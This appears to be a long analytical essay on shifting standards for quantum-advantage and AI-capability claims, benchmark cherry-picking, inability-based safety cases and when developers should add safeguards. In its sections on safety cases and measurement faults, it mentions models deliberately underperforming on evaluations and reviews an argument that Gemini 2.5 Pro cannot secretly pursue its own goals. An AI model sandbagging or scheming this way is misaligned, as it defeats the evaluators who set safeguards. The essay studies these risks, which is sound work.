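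Most AI bets need a judge. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that an image generator would be able to draw complicated scenes within three years. They agreed on five scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. To win, Alexander needed a program that could get every detail right in at least one of ten images for at least three of the scenes. Three months later he declared victory with images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and many readers thought other details were wrong too. Staff at a data-labelling company examined the images and agreed with the readers, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In 2025 the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that he had won with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

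Alexander turned out to be right about the technology, but he was still wrong to claim victory in 2022. Without written criteria, neither point could have been settled, and the argument over the robots could have gone on indefinitely.

An open challenge extends the same idea to anyone who wants to try. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, offers money for open-source systems that reach a set score on hidden tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, the foundation's first Grand Prize went to Yi-Chia Chen in December 2026. The test runs offline, which keeps the hidden puzzles off AI companies' computers.

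### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

The Quantum Advantage Tracker, the public site where IBM posted its July circuits, works as a standing challenge. Its *Advantage trackers* page has a section for problems whose answers are known or easy to check. One entry is a 49-qubit peaked circuit, a random-looking circuit with a hidden string that appears far more often than the others, and contestants have to find that string.

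| Method | Computer | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum, with classical processing of the samples | IBM quantum processor, then a 16-core laptop chip | 633 s + 197 s |
| Tensor network with belief propagation (BlueQubit) | One H100 GPU | 2,400 s |
| Tensor network with iterative cancellation (IBM) | One H100 GPU | 38 s |

All three methods found the right string. The quantum method, including its 197 seconds of classical processing, was almost three times as fast as the startup BlueQubit's program. IBM's classical program was then about 22 times as fast as the quantum method. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* says this kind of reversal happened within days in November 2025. In December, the quantum processor solved larger circuits of the same type in under 12 minutes, and the estimated time for the classical programs rose to almost four months. By February, new classical methods took between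 a few seconds and an hour.

Everybody worked on the same circuit and had to find the same string, so nobody could argue that a rival had solved an easier problem. The tracker has a conflict of interest, since IBM sponsors it and competes on it, but IBM's own researchers posted the program that beat IBM's machine. The site also does not specify when an unbeaten entry becomes an accepted advantage. A reader who checked in December would have seen a large quantum lead, which lasted about two months.

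### Four questions about a changed standard

Many standards change without any such record, and a reader then has to judge the change from what people say about it.

A critic who changes the standard should still acknowledge the old result. If a system met a given standard on a given date, that remains true even if someone now wants more. If the old result was unsound, perhaps because the answers had leaked, the critic should say that instead.

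**Does the new test measure the original claim?** Asking for evidence that a quantum computer's output is correct still tests the original claim, because a machine that returns wrong strings has not done the task. Usefulness is a different claim, so failing to produce a useful output would not disprove the original one.

Someone who objects to a capability claim should be able to name a result that would satisfy them. If a critic would say "that isn't real intelligence" after any possible result, the remark carries no information about the machine. A company's claim is equally uninformative if the company cannot name a finding that would make it withdraw the claim.

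**Does the rule apply to both sides?** The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called the score clear evidence that AI was far below human-level general intelligence, but said that a human-level score would not be evidence of the opposite. Taken literally, this breaks a rule of probability, because if failing a test lowers the chance that a system is generally intelligent, passing has to raise it.

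A pass and a failure can change an estimate by different amounts, though. Suppose someone gives a system a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a narrower one 60% of the time. A failure would lower the 20% to 3%, while a pass would raise it only to 28%. The post could fairly have called a pass weak evidence, but not irrelevant.

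### The demand for usefulness

Hangleiter asked the audiences at two of his talks whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, without defining the term, and fewer than half thought so. One talk was at a quantum research centre's annual retreat and the other at a programme at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California. He gives no exact counts. A "no" could have meant that classical computers had caught up, that nobody had verified the output, or that the task was pointless.

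Critics of quantum advantage claims are often accused of judging earlier experiments by new criteria. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved* argues that they did this with usefulness, verification and economic relevance. It is right about usefulness. Preskill's 2012 definition did not require it, and even Hangleiter, who defends the experiments, calls their task "(nearly) useless".

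There is also a strong case for demanding a useful task. Governments and investors are paying for advances in chemistry, materials and code-breaking, and none of these applications needs random strings. Random circuit sampling was designed to favour quantum computers as much as possible. Celebrating success on a task chosen because it is hard for classical computers can easily mislead the people who fund the field.

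*The vast world of quantum advantage*, by Huang, Preskill and colleagues, lists usefulness as one of five properties of an ideal quantum advantage. The second column below gives rough versions of the paper's definitions, and the last two columns apply them to random circuit sampling and to factoring large numbers on a future error-corrected machine.

| Property | Meaning | Random circuit sampling | Factoring |
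| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Strong evidence that classical technology cannot keep up | Strong for nearly perfect circuits, weaker for noisy ones | Strong, after decades of failed attempts |
| Typicality | Holds for a large share of naturally occurring cases | Holds for most random circuits, which do not occur naturally | Holds for the numbers used in encryption |
| Robustness | Survives noise and imperfections | Up to a limit | With error correction |
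| Verifiability | Someone can check the answer efficiently | Not from the strings alone | Yes, by multiplying |
| Usefulness | Practical value | Almost none | Code-breaking |

Preskill's 2012 definition set a minimum, and this list, which he helped write, describes what researchers should aim for, so the two are consistent. A critic who requires all five properties would have to reject Google's 2019 claim even if nobody had simulated Sycamore.

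Judged by the four questions, the demand for usefulness is fair in some cases and not in others. People who say "they beat classical computers at a useless task, now let them do a useful one" accept the old result and set a new target, which is fair. People who say that no advantage exists because the task is useless are changing the original claim. Most of them could easily name a result that would satisfy them, such as a chemistry calculation that a company would pay for. The standard should also apply to both sides, and some companies have invited the demand by claiming usefulness themselves. Q-CTRL announced "practical quantum advantage", so asking who needed the result was part of checking that claim.

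Defenders change the task too. In January 2026, Hangleiter defined the task in the noisy experiments as sampling from any quantum state with at least a certain fidelity. But random coin flips meet that definition. If the amplitudes in the ideal state of a large random circuit keep their phases but are all made equal in size, the result is a new state. Measuring it yields every string equally often, as coin flips would. Its fidelity with the ideal state is about π/4, or 0.79, far more than the 0.001 or so of the early experiments.

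By September Hangleiter had closed this gap. The sampler must now be able to measure the same state in any of several ways, chosen after it has prepared the state. Hangleiter concedes that the original papers never claimed this, and that most of the experiments measured each circuit in only one way, so readers have to trust that the machines could have done the others equally well. The change is fair because he discloses it and it makes the task harder for the quantum machine as well as for anyone trying to fake the result classically. But it cannot save Google's 2019 claim, which was that its machine achieved a high cross-entropy score that classical computers could not feasibly match.

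### Hagar and Aaronson on the burden of proof

In July 2026 two scholars disagreed about who has the burden of proof. In *The NISQ Trap*, Hagar argues that the defeats of noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) computers, which run without full error correction, were not accidents, because the only circuits these machines can run well are ones that classical methods can simulate. Hagar calls this a "closed loop" and concludes that, after more than thirty announcements, defenders of these machines have to produce a demonstration that breaks the pattern.

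The peaked circuits and Q-CTRL's chain of electrons fit this argument well, but Hagar's opening example, an experiment that simulated interacting particles on a trapped-ion computer, fits it less well. The classical reply reproduced the part in which the particles do not interact, but the hardest interacting case would need about 10^25 samples. Hagar accepts that the experiment's main claim still stands.

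Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied a week later in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He says that, unless someone finds a breakthrough algorithm, sampling experiments clearly passed existing classical computers about two years ago. Simulating deep random circuits of about 100 qubits, such as those run by Google and Quantinuum, "still seems pretty hopeless" to him. Quantinuum's ion-trap machines are especially hard to simulate because they make so few errors. Hangleiter puts the fidelity of the ion-trap experiments at around 0.1, about fifty times Sycamore's, so a classical program can save much less work by allowing errors.

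Hagar replied in the comments that a theorem covers such circuits as they grow, but agreed that nobody has reproduced the samples and that it is an open question whether current machines fall within the theorem's practical range. Both scholars think the samples are too hard to verify and that the real goal is a fault-tolerant computer, which corrects its errors as it runs.

Aaronson puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that large quantum computers are possible, because they would have to explain how a classical computer could efficiently simulate every realistic quantum system. Hagar replies that the theory of error correction assumes well-behaved noise, which quantum mechanics does not guarantee. The mathematician Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic, proposed splitting the burden, with supporters showing that engineers can overcome the obstacles and sceptics showing that any lasting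 obstacle comes from physics.

Kalai's split works because each side has to support its own claim. Aaronson's argument is persuasive about quantum computing in general, but it cannot establish that a particular experiment beat every classical program. The experimenters should bear the burden of proving that. Quantinuum and Google have done so for random circuits, as far as anyone can, by publishing circuits that other people have failed to simulate. Hagar would need a working simulation, rather than a theorem about very large circuits, to undermine that evidence.

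Hagar names a result that would settle the matter. A machine's error rate after correction, multiplied by the depth of the circuit it runs, must stay below the level at which noise erases the computation. The US Department of Energy wants a machine by 2028 that can run 100,000 difficult gates with an error rate of 10^−8. At that rate, about one run in a thousand would have an error at one of those gates. A machine that met the target would satisfy Hagar, and any sceptic who then asked for a different result would have to justify the change.

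### Chess and the Turing test

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions per second and could do nothing but play chess.

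People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after Deep Blue's win moved the goalposts, but they had a good reason. They could see how Deep Blue worked, and its method would not help with anything else. The honest conclusion was that Hofstadter's guess had been wrong and that chess requires less than people had assumed. Denying that Deep Blue played chess well, or claiming that nobody had ever taken chess seriously as a test, would have been dishonest.

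The Turing test had a clearer standard. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges text with a person and a machine and must identify the person. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute versions of the game. Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character and 36% of the time without that instruction, both above Turing's 30%.

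The same experiment gave a reason to distrust the standard. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled questioners 23% of the time, only seven points below Turing's threshold. A critic can therefore fairly say that models pass the Turing test but passing means less than Turing hoped, which is different from saying that they have not really passed.

### Successive versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice. After OpenAI's o3 scored well on the original puzzles in December 2024, ARC Prize (2025) said future versions would focus on tasks that people still find easy and AI finds hard. The second version came out in March 2025. According to ARC Prize (2025), at least two people had solved each of its tasks within two attempts, while public AI systems scored in single digits. The third version came out a year later, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches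 untrained humans* described the first two as "effectively saturated" by then.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. In March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

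This is a good case for the four questions because many people saw the new versions as retreats. ARC Prize clearly acknowledged the result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone and reports that one of the foundation's own predictions failed. The foundation's researchers had expected AI to need more moves than people, but in one run Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

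Whether the new test measures the original claim depends on what was claimed. If the claim was only that a system solved the first version's puzzles, results on the third version don't affect it. But ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and games that require exploration test a part of that definition that static puzzles leave out. The foundation also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add that condition after seeing Astra's score. Semafor made a stronger claim for the test in its headline, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

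If designers look for tasks that AI fails, AI will score low on them at first, so the 0.26% was weak evidence of how far AI was from human ability overall. The rise to 62.7% in under six months is more informative, because the designers had fixed the games before Astra played them.

ARC Prize does worst on naming a result that would satisfy it. Its stated aim is to shrink the gap between people and AI towards zero, which suggests it would be satisfied when nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. But the foundation hasn't said how long people would have to search, or who would decide that they had failed. Without such a limit, someone could always postpone the conclusion by finding one more odd puzzle.

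Memory makes the rule harder to apply to both sides. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while a human player remembers the whole game. The harness with OpenAI's memory features is arguably closer to human conditions, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, so ARC Prize is right to publish both scores.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

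*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. Chen and colleagues assume that people are generally intelligent. Since no person is perfect or good at everything, they argue, it would be unfair to require either of a machine. People also judge one another's intelligence by behaviour alone. Current models pass the Turing test, win gold medals in mathematics and help to prove new theorems. Chen and colleagues therefore consider them generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They compare sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next step to people defending a dogma.

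Their strongest point is that models and people should be judged by the same standard. If an arithmetic mistake shows that a model cannot reason, the same mistake should show that a person cannot reason, but nobody concludes that about people.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at many separate tasks is not general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by redefining AGI. He is right that such a redefinition would move the goalposts in the other direction, by lowering the standard. But the term never had a very exact meaning, and Semafor reports that the physicist who coined it has himself said that AGI is here. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) answers the question in *Nature* with yes in one sense and no in another.

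Another objection is that people know how language models were built, whereas the concept of intelligence came from the natural example of humans. Good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person, as it was for Deep Blue. The fact that someone built the machine is not enough to support this objection. Critics of Deep Blue could point to a method that explained its success at chess and would not transfer to other tasks. Critics of language models should be able to do the same, which becomes harder as the range of tasks grows.

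The dispute intensified in September, when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same milestone, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It also notes that Astra does not necessarily have every ability shown across several AI systems. For example, OpenAI credited its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluids, to an unreleased model stronger than Astra.

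In December 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten varied tasks, with an agreed panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so accepting the bet also showed how confident he was. Whatever one thinks of the ten tasks, Marcus has named a result that would count as strong evidence against him, whereas Huang and Brockman have named none that would count against them.

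### Developers that choose their own tests

Developers can get a better result without changing any test by choosing which scores to announce. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from the harness with OpenAI's memory features and Sol's from the standard one. On the standard harness the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, still a very large improvement. With the memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at the maximum setting without them. Nobody can say how much of the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% comes from the model until someone runs Sol with the same features.

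Choosing the benchmark gives a developer even more freedom. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers named in the announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about the model.

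These figures show that a reader often cannot compare two models using their announcements, even when every number is correct. They do not prove that anyone hid bad results. An image generator needs different tests from a programming model, and old benchmarks become too easy. Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements, not the longer technical documents, and could not see scores that companies never published.

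Selecting which benchmarks to report can also create an apparent lead between equally good models. Suppose two such models compete on 20 benchmarks, with each result as random as a coin toss. Each model has a more than 99% chance of winning at least five. Its developer can then publish only those five and report winning all of them, and the rival's developer can do the same with five others.

Dropping a benchmark is harder to judge, since some should be dropped. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a test on which its own agent had done badly, it published a detailed audit. An independent audit had already found similar faults. A developer that stops mentioning a test without explanation gives readers nothing to check. Developers could avoid the suspicion that they drop tests because of bad scores by publishing their list of benchmarks before they know the results, reporting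 every result, and giving a final score and a reason for any benchmark they retire.

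## How capability evidence should bear on a safety threshold

A developer that announces only its best scores mostly misleads customers. The consequences are more serious when whether the developer has to add safeguards depends on a score. Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or stop. A company that wants to release a model quickly therefore has a reason to prefer a low score.

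Scientists normally doubt a claim that a model can do something new until someone demonstrates it. If the same rule governed safeguards, a model would go without them until someone proved it dangerous, and the first proof might be an attack. A developer that releases a model without safeguards is relying on the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous task. The developer benefits from this claim and has the best access to the model, so the developer should have to provide evidence for it.

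*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two views of who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Righetti also points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. However, a failed test is evidence of safety only if the model failed because it lacked the ability.

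### Better elicitation and better algorithms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no model succeed and might have wrongly concluded that none could. An attacker could easily afford a larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens on shorter tasks cost about $10 each on average.

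IBM's first quantum advantage claim of 2026 failed in the same way, when a better algorithm appeared for existing hardware. But wrongly claiming that a model lacks a capability can do more damage than wrongly claiming quantum advantage. Once the model is released, anyone can look for a better way to use it, and the first sign that someone has found one may be an attack rather than a paper. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, it can't take them back.

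Academic papers are a poor substitute for a thorough search. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The 10.45-point figure relies partly on estimated test dates, and the gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on, and about half of all abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. As *Frontier Lag* acknowledges, the best model might have failed too, but papers like these give little support to a claim that a new model can't do something.

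### The inability argument step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first ones for advanced AI to rely on inability. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares this to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. If the robber is an adult in jail, the argument depends on the jail, as it does on safeguards once a model has crossed a threshold. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. Such arguments usually have four steps:

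1. The developer lists the ways people could use the model to cause severe harm. One might be that a person without technical training attacks critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest harmful tasks, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.
2. For each item on the list, evaluators choose a rule-out test, which is easier than the dangerous task, so that failing it is evidence that the model is below the threshold. For cyberattacks they might use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string.
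3. Evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and further training on the test tasks.
4. The developer shows that a margin remains between what the model can do and the dangerous task, to allow for better prompts and tools that people may find later.

The first step fails if the list is incomplete, which it may be because governments keep some methods of attack secret and AI may make new ones possible. Starting with the easiest tasks also carries some risk, because what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. For instance, GPT-5 Pro solved logic formulas at higher difficulty levels than it solved the Tower of Hanoi.

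A rule-out test fails if the model can cause the harm by a route that doesn't need the tested skill. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model performs badly on. Elicitation can understate the model's ability because an attacker has better training data than the evaluators, or because the human solutions used for training don't suit the way the model would solve the task. A model might also underperform deliberately.

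Margins can disappear quickly. When AISI tested models released up to February 2026 on the simulated company network, the best run completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps. A model from April completed all 32. A developer who had expected the ten-step margin to hold for the next generation of models would have been misled.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published argument of this type, Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The outside reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in actual use. The safety case didn't make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term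 memory, which could make it more capable than the version tested.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm would require a model to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Their counterexamples were accidents, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Unlike an employee who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur would have to plan how to get a harmful change accepted. But the accidents show that a single accepted change can cause enormous damage, so the safety case needed more evidence for its premise than it gave.

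### How much elicitation adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 with much larger budgets than usual and many answers allowed per task. The table shows average gains in points. Its two columns of gains overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from more submissions |
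| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

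When a model made several submissions, the result counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring suits an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't.

Larger token budgets raised measured capability much more on cyber tasks. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testing with a small budget can therefore make a threshold look further away than it is and make progress towards it look slower.

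The best public measurement of the effect of further training comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI published its weights. The original model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored higher than the expert baseline of about 20%. A test that counted refusals as failures would have missed this ability.

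In cybersecurity the same approach added little. None of the additional methods the team tried, such as training on successful solutions or choosing the best of several next steps, added more than four points, and the model still solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. That result is more than a year old, and AISI found that models released since November 2025 make much better use of large budgets on cyber tasks. Developers therefore can't add a standard correction to a score for missing elicitation, and have to measure the effect again for each model and each kind of task.

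### Thirty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in 30 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. The chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095,

so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Medical researchers use this shortcut for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require it.

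A success rate of 10% is high for a dangerous task, because someone who can make ten independent attempts will probably succeed at least once. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 1% takes about 300 test attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 30 attempts are five runs on each of six tasks, and the model either always solves a task or never does, the evaluator has six independent results instead of 30. The upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can solve is then 39%.

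More importantly, the bound applies only to the method the evaluator tried. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. With the smaller budget, it would fail all 30 attempts about one time in five. The evaluator would then report an upper bound of 10%, which would be correct for 2 million tokens, but an attacker with 50 million would succeed at three times that rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises that, before applying the formula to a drug trial, reviewers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects.

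The same problem affects trials that measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Of the 77 with access to AI models, four (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

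The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates with and without the models runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, the models would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends testing whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. This trial would be evidence that the models were below a threshold of a threefold improvement, but it would leave open whether they were below a twofold one. Either way, the result applies to mid-2025 models used by novices, who often struggled to get accurate answers from them.

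### When safeguards are worth adding

Suppose safeguards cost 1, the expected harm from a model with the dangerous capability is 100, and safeguards would halve that harm. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, then

expected loss without safeguards = 100p

expected loss with safeguards = 1 + 50p.

Suppose adding a safeguard causes a loss of 1, and leaving out one that is needed causes a loss of 50. If p is the probability that the safeguard is needed, adding it has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/50, or 2%. No journal would publish a discovery that its own researchers considered only 2% likely to be real. Both standards are reasonable because the mistakes do different amounts of harm: adding a needless safeguard loses 1, while leaving out a needed one loses 49 more than adding it would.

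More generally, safeguards are worth adding when p is greater than their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the 2% threshold would rise to 10%. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, it would fall to 0.2%. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and Goemans and colleagues prefer thresholds in words because they don't think current tests can support a number. The calculation is still a good reason not to wait for proof.

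The 2% is the probability that the model has the capability, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% bound on a success rate. To connect a test result to this decision, a developer also needs to know how often the test would catch a dangerous model. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is over the threshold, and the test detects 60% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

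(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%,

which is still well above 2%. The test would have to detect about 92% of dangerous models to bring it down to 2%. A developer can partly check this by running the same test on models already known to have the ability. Without such a check, a report that the test found nothing could mean very little.

### Which measurement faults are dangerous

A fault that raises scores and one that lowers them are equally bad for a league table. At a safety threshold, a fault that raises scores can make a system appear to have crossed the threshold when it hasn't, while one that lowers them can hide that it has.

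| Fault | Effect on the result | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Score too high | Needless safeguards |
| Tests that check too little | Score too high | Needless safeguards |
| Shortcuts | Score too high | Needless safeguards, unless an attacker could use the shortcut too |
| Over-strict tests or wrong answer keys | Score too low | Missing a crossed threshold |
| Weak elicitation, including small budgets and refusals | Score too low | Missing a crossed threshold |
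| Deliberate underperformance | Score too low | Missing a crossed threshold |
| Human baseline set too high | Model looks too weak | Missing a crossed threshold |

Contamination can strengthen a claim that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails even after seeing the answers is less likely to have it. Overly strict tests are worse, because they can make a threshold impossible to reach. A model that had not seen leaked answers could score at most about 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so a safeguard triggered at 85% would never have taken effect for such a model, however good it was at fixing bugs.

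Evaluators checking a record score should read the successful runs first, since these may come from leaks or shortcuts, while those checking a claim that a model can't do something should start with the failed runs. Wallace and colleagues found that their model failed at cyber tasks because it wasted time on slow commands, made errors in using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems, so such failures are weak evidence that it lacks the underlying skill. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators of the most serious risks to keep improving the prompts and tools until failures of this kind stop appearing and further effort adds little.

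### The case against very cautious triggers

Safeguards have downsides beyond the money a developer spends on them. The knowledge that helps an attacker also helps doctors and network defenders, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes block these users too. The calculation should include these lost benefits. If they raise the total downside of safeguards from 1 to 5, the probability at which safeguards become worthwhile rises from 2% to 10%.

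Very cautious triggers also produce many false alarms. If 50 models each had a 2% probability of a dangerous capability, on average 49 would not have it. Staff who have dealt with many needless alarms may ignore the next one, and a company that keeps paying for unnecessary safeguards has a reason to weaken its threshold. Developers can reduce this problem by saying that they cannot rule out the capability, which would be true of all 50 models, instead of calling each model dangerous, which would be false of nearly all of them.

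Critics can also say that the burden of proof has no limit, since there is always another prompt to try. If no amount of testing could support a claim that a model lacks a capability, the threshold would become a ban. Developers and regulators can avoid this by agreeing in advance when testing may stop. AISI is working on one such rule, under which testers increase the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks.

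Caution is easiest to justify when a safeguard is cheap and the developer can remove it later. Extra monitoring, for example, can end once better tests show that the model lacks the ability. Expensive safeguards are harder to justify. If delaying a release cost $20 million and halved a harm of $100 million that the ability would cause, the delay would be worthwhile only if the probability that the model has the ability exceeded 40%. A developer should therefore adopt cheap safeguards at a lower probability than expensive ones.

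## How AI developers have applied and changed their thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them; Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by November 2026. Judging what such commitments are worth requires looking at what the companies did when a model came close to a threshold, and at what they rewrote around that time.

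### What follows from reaching a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It sets thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, for sabotage by AI systems that organizations rely on, and for automating research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. For known weapons, it promises to keep at least its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include filters on requests and answers, access controls for trusted users, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

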